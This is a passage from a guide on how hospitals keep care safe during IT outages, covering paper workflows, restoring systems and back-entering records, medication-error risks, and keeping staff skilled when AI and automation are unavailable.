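Paper makes nearly every task slower, so a hospital in a long outage has to do less. Monadnock cancelled outpatient laboratory and imaging appointments and some major surgery, but kept minor procedures such as endoscopy and carpal tunnel operations, according to McLaughlin. This choice was sensible because a major operation may need blood tests, a blood transfusion and several days of medicines afterwards. Postponing an elective operation can still harm the patient, because "elective" only means that staff can schedule it in advance, and a tumour, for example, keeps growing during the delay. A surgeon should review each postponed case and set a date by which the patient must have the operation, at that hospital or another.

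The pharmacy can also reduce its own work. Karas recommends supplying several days of medicine at once, with top-ups, and getting medical approval to hold non-critical items such as vitamins. In an invented hospital with 200 inpatients taking ten regular medicines each, the number of items to pick by hand might fall like this:

- Normal daily work: 200 × 10 = 2,000 items
- After postponing operations, with 160 inpatients: 160 × 10 = 1,600
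- After holding two non-critical medicines per patient: 160 × 8 = 1,280
- After supplying three days at once, if one order in ten changes each day: (1,280 + 128 + 128) ÷ 3 = 512 items a day on average

If each item takes 30 seconds to pick and check, the work falls from nearly 17 staff-hours a day to just over four. The real saving would be smaller, because counting out three days' supply of tablets takes longer than counting out one day's supply.

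A three-day supply also leaves medicines in the patient's drawer after a doctor has stopped them, and by the third day these could be nearly a fifth of the items. Nurses therefore have to work from the paper record, never from the drawer's contents, and the pharmacy should keep supplying high-risk medicines such as blood thinners one day at a time. Some patients also need to stay on their vitamins. Thiamine (vitamin B1), for example, can prevent brain damage in a patient withdrawing from alcohol, so a doctor or pharmacist should check why each patient is taking a vitamin before it is stopped.

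Diverting ambulances reduces the number of very sick patients who arrive without warning, but the emergency department stays open. Monadnock still accepted people who came on their own and transferred those who needed specialized care. Someone having a heart attack may arrive in a relative's car, so the department still needs emergency medicines, a way to get blood results and a plan for transferring the patient.

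### The burden on nearby hospitals

Diverted patients add to the work of other hospitals. Cheshire Medical Center, in nearby Keene, asked ambulance crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when it was medically appropriate and safe, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). One hospital's outage was therefore affecting where another hospital's patients went more than three weeks after it began. Even a small hospital that normally receives six ambulances a day would divert more than 150 in 26 days.

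Nearby hospitals may also depend on services from the hospital whose systems have failed. When a cyberattack hit the University of Vermont Health Network during the pandemic, neighbouring Northwestern Medical Center warned of slower results for some tests because it used the network's laboratory. Waiting for these results could delay some of its planned operations. It also cared for patients whose health records the network held, and was temporarily taking extra referrals.

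Cardiac arrest figures from hospitals near an attacked one suggest that these effects can be dangerous. Before a hospital starts diverting patients, it should phone its neighbours and tell them which laboratory and imaging services they are about to lose. When it transfers a patient, it should send a paper list of allergies, current medicines and last-dose times, because the receiving team probably cannot look them up.

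### Checking and restarting the systems

When the electronic systems return, staff have to switch again, copying everything recorded on paper into them. Vizient warns that recovery can take much longer than the outage. Public accounts of the outages at Humber River and Ascension describe the move to paper in far more detail than the move back. The steps below are therefore based on how the systems depend on one another, and they have not been compared with alternatives.

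Engineers first have to confirm that the systems are sound. After an attack, this means checking that no malware remains and that the backup is clean. A restored system may fail again. Heywood Hospital in Massachusetts had a network problem on 12 October 2025 and restored services later that day. The next day it lost its phones and network and had to divert ambulances again, according to *Massachusetts hospitals contend with IT outage* in Becker's Hospital Review. Becker's does not say whether the two failures had the same cause. Wards should keep their paper forms out for at least a day after the systems are restored.

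Clinical staff then need to test the allergy warnings with a fictional patient. They order a medicine for this patient, follow the order to the pharmacy queue, the cabinet and the administration record, then cancel it and check that it disappears from all three. They should also ask when the last backup ran. If it ran at midnight and the system failed at 2 a.m., two hours of entries may be missing from both the restored system and the paper records.

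A set order of restarting prevents one system from working with another's missing information:

| Order | System | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient list | Every order, label and result has to belong to the right patient |
| 2 | Allergies, laboratory results and orders | Pharmacists need them to review medicines |
| 3 | Pharmacy queue and administration record | Nurses need reviewed orders and last-dose times |
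| 4 | Cabinets and barcode scanning | They rely on the orders being correct |
| 5 | Pump links and AI tools | They can give wrong rates or advice if the record is incomplete |

Hospitals often return to their normal systems in stages. On 31 October, nearly three weeks after the first failure at Heywood, the hospital's parent organization said that inpatient units, clinics, laboratory and imaging were back on the electronic record but a few departments were not, according to Gardner Magazine's *An Update from Heywood Healthcare* (2025).

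A staged return creates a new risk that patients will miss doses when they move between a ward on paper and a ward on screen, as happened at King's College Hospital when patients moved between incompatible prescribing systems. Each patient should have only one official record at a time, and a pharmacist should check the medicines of anyone who moves. The paper record remains official until the ward's announced changeover, even if the screens are working.

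### Choosing what to enter

Back-entry means entering paper records into the electronic system after it returns. Entering everything may take too long. If 200 inpatients each received 15 doses a day during a five-day outage, staff would have 15,000 doses to enter. At 30 seconds each, that would take 125 hours. Entering only each patient's current medicines and the last dose of each would take about 17 hours, assuming ten medicines per patient. Staff can scan the remaining pages into the record as images.

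Staff need to know the last dose of each medicine, however long ago it was. Some patients take methotrexate once a week for arthritis, for example, and a second dose two days later could be fatal. For painkillers and sedatives that patients take as needed, nurses need to know every dose from the past 24 hours to avoid exceeding the daily limit. Staff also need to know any new allergies, the patient's current weight, important test results and the rate of every running infusion.

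Before staff enter new orders from paper, a pharmacist and a doctor should go through the old orders in the system and cancel the ones that no longer apply. The restored record may show each patient's treatment as it was when the system failed, so a blood thinner that a doctor stopped on the second day of the outage could still be listed as active. When staff enter an order from paper, they should make clear that the patient has already had the first doses, or the pharmacy may prepare them again.

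### A dose given twice

In a hypothetical case, an 80 kg man is taking the blood thinner enoxaparin for a clot in his lung. He gets 80 mg every 12 hours, at 2:00 and 14:00, and the hospital has been using paper records for five days.

- 14:00: His nurse gives 80 mg and signs the paper record.
- 14:30: The electronic record returns. It lists ten enoxaparin doses as missed. Nobody believes that, so a colleague clears the old ones but leaves today's 14:00 dose, which looks merely late.
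- 14:45: The nurse hands over to the next shift, and the ward starts using the screen.
- 15:00: The new nurse sees the overdue dose, scans the wristband and the syringe, and gives another 80 mg.

The patient has now had 160 mg of enoxaparin in an hour. The drug takes three to five hours to reach its full effect, so the second dose adds almost fully to the first, and he looks no different at 15:00 than at 14:00. The scan missed the error because it checked the patient, drug and dose against a record that lacked the earlier injection. Asking him "Have you already had your injection this afternoon?" might have stopped the error if he was awake and not confused.

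Entering paper records into the system after an outage can hide when a dose was given, or that it was given at all. If a patient received doses at 14:00 and 15:00, and a clerk enters the first at 17:00 without changing the time, the record will show doses at 15:00 and 17:00. A clerk who sees two doses an hour apart may also mistake one for a duplicate entry and delete it. Staff should enter the time the patient received each dose and check with the nurses before deleting anything.

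The ward can prevent the error by entering last-dose times before nurses start using the electronic record. If the ward changed over at 16:00 instead of 14:45, somebody would have had time to enter the 14:00 dose. For the first day, nurses should also check every dose shown as overdue against the paper record before giving it. Marking all of these doses as "given" would clear the screen faster but hide any that patients had missed.

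If staff discover the double dose, they tell the doctor at once, watch for bleeding and hold the 2:00 injection until the doctor decides what to do. Protamine can partly reverse enoxaparin, so finding the error at 16:00 is much better than finding it the next morning.

### Temporary patients, controlled drugs and the final comparison

Patients who arrived during the outage may have a temporary entry in the dispensing cabinet, a handwritten number in the laboratory and an older record under their own name. Staff have to combine these without merging two people's records. They should match the name, date of birth and at least one other detail, such as the address, because large hospitals may treat several people with the same name. If a patient arrived unconscious, the entries should stay separate until staff have confirmed the patient's identity. A wrong match is worse than a delay because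 it can put one patient's allergies and medicines in another's record.

For controlled drugs, the pharmacy compares the stock with the paper log. If a ward started with 40 vials of morphine, received 20 and recorded 43 as given and 2 as broken, it should have 15 left. If it has 14, one vial is missing. Somebody may have stolen it, or a nurse may have given it during an emergency without writing it down, in which case a patient's record lacks a dose of morphine. The pharmacy should count the stock before staff put the paper log away, while they still remember the shift.

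Staff have to restore the cabinets' normal settings and turn off critical override. The pharmacy also has to find any doses it borrowed. Their barcodes may be missing from the hospital's system, so if the doses stay in stock, nurses may find packets that don't scan and get used to bypassing the scanner.

Before a ward stops using paper records, one person reads each patient's allergies, current medicines, doses and last-dose times aloud from the paper while another checks them against the screen. At three minutes per patient, a 30-bed ward needs an hour and a half, or three staff-hours. If that is too much at once, the ward can start with patients on insulin, blood thinners, opioids or infusions, and keep the rest on paper until their records have been checked.

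Patients who have already gone home need a shorter check because they are no longer receiving hospital doses. Their next doctor will still rely on the electronic record, so staff should first enter new allergies, changed medicines and test results that arrived after discharge. Someone also has to phone any patient whose late result calls for treatment.

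## Keeping staff able to work without automation

Printed recipes and a working scale are of little use if nobody on the shift can mix a bag by hand. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of US healthcare workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### Fading skills, missing skills and unpractised procedures

A pharmacist who mixed injections by hand for ten years and then supervised a robot for five may be slow and inaccurate in an outage. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine has taken over the work that exercised it. She needs regular practice at mixing by hand.

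A technician who joined after the robot arrived may never have mixed an IV bag by hand. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, call this "never-skilling" and consider it a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. This is their judgement in a narrative review, not a measured comparison. A technician who never learned the skill needs teaching from the beginning and supervision for the first attempts, rather than a refresher course.

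Even experienced staff may lack some of the skills they need to work without automation. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician's expertise varies from one kind of case to another. An intensive care nurse with 20 years' experience may never have calculated an infusion rate without a pump's drug library.

A nurse who can calculate perfectly may still not know where the ward keeps its paper medication records. Nearly half of the downtime events that Larsen's team studied involved a missing or unfollowed procedure. More arithmetic practice would not have fixed that, but walking through the ward's procedure once or twice a year might, and it takes less time than a hospital-wide drill.

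A manager can tell these problems apart by asking each person to do the task with the written procedure in front of them. Someone who then does it well only needed to know the procedure. If someone still struggles, the manager should ask whether they have ever done the task.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most direct evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

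The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), or six fewer patients in every 100 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers excluded each centre's first 100 examinations with AI to give the doctors time to adjust.

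The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed between the periods. The later patients included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced.

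Budzyń and colleagues defended their short study periods by arguing that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. This makes other time-based explanations less likely, but it is then surprising that AI could erode those skills so quickly. A lapse in attention would be easier to explain. The researchers themselves suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

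Workload is a more serious objection. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors with more patients may have inspected each bowel faster. The researchers list this as a possible confounder, but had no record of inspection times.

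In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI helped that much in Poland, the doctors using it should have done better than before, unless heavier workloads or different patients were lowering detection for everyone. They suspect instead that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because regular exposure to AI had made the doctors in the comparison groups worse, but their data fit both explanations.

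*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays another objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, narrowly missing statistical significance. That is a drop of about 20%, close to the relative fall in the main result, so this measure is weaker evidence against deskilling than the objection suggests. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, so the doctors may have been missing mostly the less dangerous growths.

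The results also varied between centres. The detection rate fell most, by 12.1 points, at the centre where it had started highest, at 39.7%. The researchers acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to drop back towards the average anyway.

In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. In a published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study, which has the same title, as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to find out whether the deskilling effect is real.

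### Later studies of unassisted performance

Sánchez's October 2026 review found no other direct study of skill retention, but at least two had been published by then, and neither found a decline.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure is easier to record than adenoma detection because it needs no laboratory test.

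| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a large lasting loss is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they had also gained many months of experience, which could hide a loss.

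*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients at one centre over three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI. In the other rooms, doctors with high detection rates kept improving and those with low rates stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the study left out beginners. Doctors could also have improved over three years for other reasons.

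Pedersen and colleagues note that a difference in timing could explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their work without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss may have faded as they got used to working without it again. An outage is more like the Polish situation, because staff who used the tool yesterday suddenly have to manage without it. A month-long average could look normal even if performance was poor in the first few days, which matter most in urgent care.

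Deskilling from AI is plausible but unproven, and its size is unknown. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, reports no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound. Colonoscopy is also a planned examination, so findings about it may not apply to urgent care.

### What experiments outside the clinic add

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment outside medicine that randomly assigned people to use AI on fraction problems and then took it away. People who had been using AI solved fewer problems once it was gone and skipped more of them. Skipping matters during downtime because a nurse who gives up on a calculation and asks a busy colleague for help adds to that colleague's work, even if she could have done the calculation herself.

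The kind of help AI gives also matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a school mathematics trial by Bastani's team in which unrestricted AI improved pupils' practice results but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A tutor designed to guide pupils through the work largely prevented this harm. In a surgical training study, *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees who learned to stitch kidney wounds with AI showing them an expert's movements did better than a control group, even when tested without the guidance. AI can therefore teach a skill, as long as the trainee still does the work.

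Managers should judge readiness by watching staff work without the tool, because good performance with it does not show that they can manage alone. A pharmacy, for example, has to watch its technicians mix drugs without software. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI, then alone again. In the last round, those who had used AI solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the gap does not prove that AI harmed anyone. But the AI users scored lower in the last round than they had with help, while the other group kept improving.

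### How quickly skills fade, and how often to refresh them

The evidence on timing is clearer for resuscitation because a training manikin can score every chest compression. In a trial by Anderson and colleagues, published in the journal Resuscitation in 2019, 167 people practised every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, the researchers counted how many could do two minutes of excellent compressions.

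| Practice interval | Excellent after a year |
|---|---|
| Monthly | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 15% |

The monthly group had only 26 people, so the 58% is uncertain, but the trial still favours short, frequent sessions over one long session a year. It also shows that most people who practise once a year cannot be relied on to perform at a high standard a year later.

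These intervals don't transfer directly to pharmacy work. Chest compressions are one repeated movement, while preparing an injection combines hand movements with arithmetic and reading labels. Most staff never do compressions between courses, whereas a technician who loads a robot still handles vials and syringes every day. Skill in dose calculation may last longer in a nurse who still works out some doses by hand. A hospital can begin with practice every month or every three months and adjust the interval to its own results. If nearly everyone still passes after three months, it can try a six-month interval.

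For sterile technique, US pharmacies already have a required test. Chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, the national book of standards for medicines, covers sterile compounding. The version that took effect in November 2023 requires staff to prove their technique before they start and then at set intervals:

| Who | Interval for repeating the tests |
|---|---|
| Staff who make Category 1 or 2 preparations | At least every 6 months |
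| Staff who make Category 3 preparations | At least every 3 months |
| Supervisors who do not compound | At least every 12 months |

The categories depend partly on where the pharmacy makes a preparation and how long the pharmacy may keep it before use. Category 3 allows the longest storage, which gives any microbes more time to multiply.

Staff wash and put on sterile clothing while an observer watches, then press their gloved fingertips onto plates that grow microbes. New staff must pass this test three times in a row, with no growth on the plates. In a separate test, called a media fill, staff carry out a realistic preparation using a nutrient broth instead of a drug. If microbes get in, the broth turns cloudy within 14 days. After the preparation, the tester also samples their gloves and the work surface.

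If a robot fails after a pharmacist's six-monthly test has lapsed, the 14-day wait means she cannot requalify in time to help. A supervisor tested only once a year has the same problem. A pharmacy should therefore keep everyone it would call on for hand preparation on the six-monthly schedule, including people who normally only supervise.

Passing the broth test is also weaker proof of sterile technique than it seems. If a technician contaminated one preparation in 20, a test with three bags would miss the problem about 86% of the time, so watching the technician work is as important as the test result. The test doesn't cover accuracy either. A technician could keep the broth sterile and still choose the wrong vial or miscalculate a dose. The chapter requires proof of sterile technique, and the pharmacy has to add its own tests of calculation and measurement.

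### Choosing which skills to keep

Staff don't have time to practise everything a machine now does, and some old skills stop being useful. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that within 15 to 20 years, surgeons were able to deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

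That happened because the newer technology became able to handle its own complications. Staff have no such alternative when a pump fails or a cabinet is disconnected. The skills most worth keeping are those a patient would need before help or a replacement could arrive. For example, every intensive care nurse should be able to calculate a norepinephrine rate, but a pharmacy may need only two or three people who can make a newborn's nutrition bag by hand, if it has ready-made bags for most other patients and a neighbouring hospital that can help.

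### Five practice routines

Pharmacies can schedule practice in preparing doses by hand. The technician makes a dose from a printed recipe, without the software's instructions, and then weighs it for immediate feedback. Practice with water and empty drug vials is inexpensive and can include a tenfold dilution or a syringe that is hard to read. Staff who normally use a robot can also do their media fill by hand, which gives them manual practice during a test that the rules already require.

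Pharmacies can keep technicians in practice by rotating them through the work that stays manual even with automation, such as preparing doses too small to weigh reliably or products without a readable barcode. If eight technicians take turns for a week at a time, each spends six or seven weeks a year on this work. Patients face no added risk because somebody would have done the work by hand anyway. If the most skilled person does this work permanently, the pharmacy depends on that person being there when the software fails. Rotation gives technicians recent experience without making them experts, so a skilled colleague should check the work of people who have just rotated in.

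**Calculation tests.** These should use whatever staff would have in an outage, including a calculator if the ward keeps one. Questions should vary the concentration, because a nurse may have memorised the rates for the standard bag. For example, a 60 kg patient needs norepinephrine at 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute from a bag containing 8 mg in 250 mL:

- Dose per hour: 0.15 × 60 × 60 = 540 micrograms
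- Concentration: 8,000 ÷ 250 = 32 micrograms per mL
- Pump rate: 540 ÷ 32 = about 17 mL an hour

A nurse who assumes the usual 4 mg bag will calculate a rate of 34 mL an hour, which gives twice the correct dose. The marker should look at the type of mistake as well as the score, since nine right answers and one tenfold error are more worrying than eight right answers and two small rounding errors. A test identifies staff who need help, but they won't learn from it unless someone goes through their mistakes with them.

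Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation without AI. According to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*, Omer Ahmad, who wrote a commentary on the Polish study, recommends the same. In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) want hospitals to schedule time for trainees to practice without any digital aids. None of these proposals comes with a trial showing that the sessions preserve skill. The Norwegian results offer indirect support, since doctors who went back to working without AI did about as well as they had before.

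Hospitals can also track results with and without AI separately, as Budzyń and Romańczyk advise in The Hospitalist, but small samples make changes hard to detect. If a doctor normally finds adenomas in 28% of patients, chance can move the figure by about nine points in either direction over 100 examinations, which is more than the fall in Poland. Detecting a six-point fall reliably would take roughly 800 examinations before and 800 after. A department could collect that many, but an individual doctor would need years.

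Staff can make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. For example, a pharmacist can write down the dose she would give a patient with poor kidney function before opening the software's suggestion. This takes a few seconds and records how often she is right without help. If the two answers differ, she has to work out why. Sánchez recommends the habit for trainees but notes that nobody has tested its effect on diagnosis.

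Experiments give only partial support to writing an answer before seeing the AI's. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on how they used an AI assistant made them leave fewer answers to it, but they did no better afterwards than people who had never had AI. Warning clinicians about AI errors may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial by Qazi's team in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who then received some deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than the others. Clinicians who write an answer first have at least thought about the case before they see a wrong suggestion. The routine doesn't suit a stroke or cardiac arrest, when even a short delay could do harm.

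If a hospital can manage only two of these routines, calculation tests and hand preparation with water are the best place to start. Both are inexpensive and let staff practise the skills they need in an outage without a mistake harming anyone. Rotating staff through manual posts costs even less where those posts already exist.

### Practising without harming patients

When staff practice by hand on real patients' doses, those patients lose the protection that automation gives them. Suppose eight technicians each make ten real doses a month by hand, or 960 a year. If they injected too little drug as often as the technicians in Toronto did (11 of 1,565 doses), about seven doses a year would reach patients 5% to 15% too weak without anyone noticing. This may not matter for most antibiotics, but it could for chemotherapy.

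Switching off AI similarly puts patients at risk. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as in the pooled trials, examining 100 people without it would miss adenomas in about eight people who would otherwise have had at least one found. The risk depends on the doctor's experience. In Norway, AI made no significant difference to what experienced doctors found, so switching it off for them might have little effect on patients. The less experienced doctors' polyp detection rate was 7.6 percentage points lower before they had AI than with it. Trainees have the most to learn from working without AI, but doing so also creates the greatest risk of missed polyps for their patients.

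Staff can often stay able to work without automation if the automated check is kept but moved to the end of the task. A technician can prepare a patient's antibiotic by hand, with a colleague scanning the vials and weighing the finished bag before it leaves the pharmacy. A radiologist can read a scan alone, write down the result and then turn on the AI. The patient still benefits from the automated check, and staff find out at once what they missed.

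Staff should practise with concentrated potassium, chemotherapy, newborn doses and infusions that support blood pressure only in simulation, because an error with these can take effect immediately or be undetectable at the final check, as when a technician draws up the wrong clear liquid. Simulation also suits rare events, since a pharmacy might wait years for a real robot failure in the middle of a batch. Simulation is less realistic because people know no patient is waiting, but adding a time limit, a ringing phone and a changed order halfway through helps.

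Low-risk real work is better than practice exercises for learning pace and stamina. A manager who watches someone prepare ten practice bags on a quiet afternoon learns little about how accurate that person will be after four hours of hand preparation.

### A year for one pharmacy team

The schedule below is for an invented team of eight technicians and four pharmacists who make only Category 1 and 2 preparations. All 12 would prepare doses by hand in an outage. The times are assumptions. Only the intervals for the sterile-technique tests follow an established standard, and the others are a starting point.

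| Activity | When | Hours per person a year | Risk to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five calculation questions, ten minutes | Every month | 2 | None |
| Hand preparation with water, weighed afterwards, 45 minutes | January, April, July, October | 3 | None |
| Sterile-technique tests, done by hand, two hours | March, September | 4 | None |
| Finding the downtime box and following its instructions, 30 minutes | June, December | 1 | None |
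| Week at the manual post, technicians only | One week in eight | No extra time | No more than usual |

This comes to ten hours per person, or 120 for the team. The pharmacy must already spend 48 of those hours on the sterile-technique tests, so 72 are new, or about nine working days shared among 12 people. Night and weekend staff need the same sessions on their own shifts, because they have the fewest colleagues to ask when a system fails.

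In January, staff might prepare a standard norepinephrine bag. In April, the bag could require an unfamiliar concentration. In July, the trainer could stop staff halfway through and ask them to decide whether the unfinished bag is safe to keep. The October session could repeat the exercise that went worst earlier in the year. Anyone who makes a tenfold error should practise again within two weeks and should not prepare high-risk doses by hand until they have passed.

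New technicians should learn to read a syringe, calculate a volume and practice mixing with water before they use the workflow software. They should then prepare real low-risk doses by hand under supervision. If they learn the software first, the pharmacy may not discover which manual skills they lack until the software fails.

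## Writing, testing and judging a downtime plan

A hospital's downtime plan has to settle in advance how staff will learn that the system is down and how every shift will know where the paper forms are kept. Without this, even a technician who practises mixing by hand every quarter is little help. The hospital also has to get staff to use the plan, since many of the events that Larsen's team studied involved procedures that nobody followed.

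### Mapping what each task depends on

Ulm University Hospital in Germany spent eight months identifying which of its tasks depended on computers and which failures would be critical. Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken*, report that the hospital had a general emergency plan, but only 1 of 60 units had its own plan for a computer failure. By the end, 54 units (90%) had one according to the paper's table, or 86.7% according to its summary. The general plan was too broad to be useful because units have different needs. An intensive care unit, for example, needs its treatment plans on paper, while a ward needs a way to order special diets when the kitchen's system is down.

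Starting from a task is easier than starting from a list of systems. *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue* (Josephson, 2026) suggests tracing how a laboratory result reaches the person who must act on it, then asking staff where they would turn if a link failed and how long they could manage that way. The table shows part of such a map for an invented intensive care unit. Each unit's doctors, nurses and pharmacists would have to set their own time limits.

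| Task | Depends on | Longest tolerable interruption | Fallback | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a seizure | Dispensing cabinet | 5 minutes | Sealed emergency kit | Someone to restock it |
| Replace a norepinephrine bag | Pharmacy queue, workflow software, label printer | 60 minutes | Phone order and a bag mixed by hand | A working phone, a printed recipe, a trained technician |
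| Check potassium during an insulin infusion | Laboratory system | 2 hours | Blood gas machine on the unit | Power, cartridges, someone who can use it |

Staff have to start the fallback well before the time limit. Suppose a norepinephrine bag has 60 minutes left when the pharmacy's systems fail, and it takes 35 minutes to order a replacement by phone, mix it, check it and deliver it. Staff then have 25 minutes to notice the failure and call. If they wait 30 minutes to see whether the system returns, the patient will be without the drug for five minutes.

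The map should also show how long staff can keep each fallback going. Ulm expected its departments' output to fall to between a third and a quarter of normal. Most outages are short. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a Dutch study of 39 outages that disrupted emergency care over 20 years, 36 of which ended within hours. The hospital should therefore plan first for an outage of a few hours, but it also needs a plan for one lasting weeks.

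Losing several systems at once can affect the same patient. AMC PSO quotes a nurse whose patient started the blood thinner warfarin during an outage while taking a cholesterol drug that strengthens its effect. No interaction warning appeared, the blood results came late, and the patient bled in the gut. Planners who map the laboratory and the warning software separately could miss this combination.

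Some of the systems a hospital depends on are outside the hospital. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* (Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues, 2021) examines an English hospital that lost electronic laboratory results for three weeks in 2016 because a system failed at the neighbouring hospital that ran its laboratory service. A list of the hospital's own computers would not have included that system. Josephson points to a free toolkit from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry group, for mapping outside suppliers.

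Maps also go out of date. Ulm's heating, ventilation and other building controls ran on a separate system, but the hospital planned to move them onto its main network, where an outage would stop them along with everything else. Someone should update the map whenever a hospital buys, connects or moves a system.

### Who can declare downtime

*Contingency Planning* (2025), one of the SAFER self-assessment guides from the US government's health technology office (ONC), recommends a written policy covering when to call a downtime, who takes charge on the clinical and technical sides, and how everyone will be told. In the toolkit *Nursing Downtime Preparedness*, Elkind, Tyler and colleagues (2022) say that the decision to call a downtime usually falls to the administrator on duty, typically the nursing supervisor, and that downtime procedures should start within two hours.

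Two hours is too long for the norepinephrine patient to wait. The nurse in charge of a unit should therefore be able to move that unit to paper at once, while the supervisor decides about the whole hospital. If the system comes back ten minutes later, the unit has only a few forms to copy into it.

AMC PSO describes a quick method, developed at Massachusetts General Hospital, for making the wider decision. A small group from departments such as IT, emergency care and nursing confers within 10 minutes of a page and decides whether the problem is a passing fault or the start of a larger failure. This could help avoid the slow start that Scantlebury and colleagues describe at another hospital. Staff in that study thought their hospital had underestimated the failure, partly because IT faults were common and it was a weekend.

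Fixed triggers make it easier for a junior supervisor at night to decide whether to declare downtime. For example, the trigger might be two units reporting the same fault, or the pharmacy receiving no orders for 15 minutes at a busy time of day. A very slow system can also count as down. ONC suggests having a computer look up a test order every minute, and treating it as a failure if the average wait over an hour exceeds five seconds.

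The plan should also name someone who can cut the connection to an attacked supplier and someone who can approve restoring it. Josephson notes that disconnecting is often quick, but gathering evidence that reconnecting is safe can take much longer.

### Forms, phones and backup records

ONC recommends keeping a paper copy of the downtime policy and at least eight hours' worth of paper forms in each care area, and another copy of the policy off site. Eight hours is enough for many outages, but a much longer one led Humber River to assemble its box of printed procedures. A hospital can keep eight hours' worth of forms on the ward and a week's supply in a central store.

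The numbers on a contact list may not work during downtime, because many hospital phones run over the computer network. ONC therefore advises having another way to alert staff, such as a chain of calls on mobile phones. Ulm has about 170 emergency phones run by an outside company. AMC PSO describes a hospital that lost its server room when a power line melted on a holiday weekend. The hospital's managers coordinated the response through a web-based messaging service that did not use its servers.

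For patient records, each type of backup covers a different part of the loss:

| Backup | What staff can do | What can make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Printed medication list | Read the orders as they stood at printing | Nobody printed it, or the orders have changed |
| Downtime computer with saved reports | Read and print recent reports without the network | Reports stopped updating, or an attack reached the computer |
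| Read-only copy of the record | Look up orders, results and allergies | The network or the login service is down |
| Separate ordering program | Send new orders | The network or the supplier's service is down |
| Standby site | Run the full record from another building | It takes hours to start, or contains the same fault |

ONC advises updating the read-only copy at least hourly and testing it weekly. The copy can still lack the latest doses, so nurses have to ask one another about them. For a large hospital, ONC describes a standby site more than 50 miles away that staff can activate in under eight hours and test every quarter.

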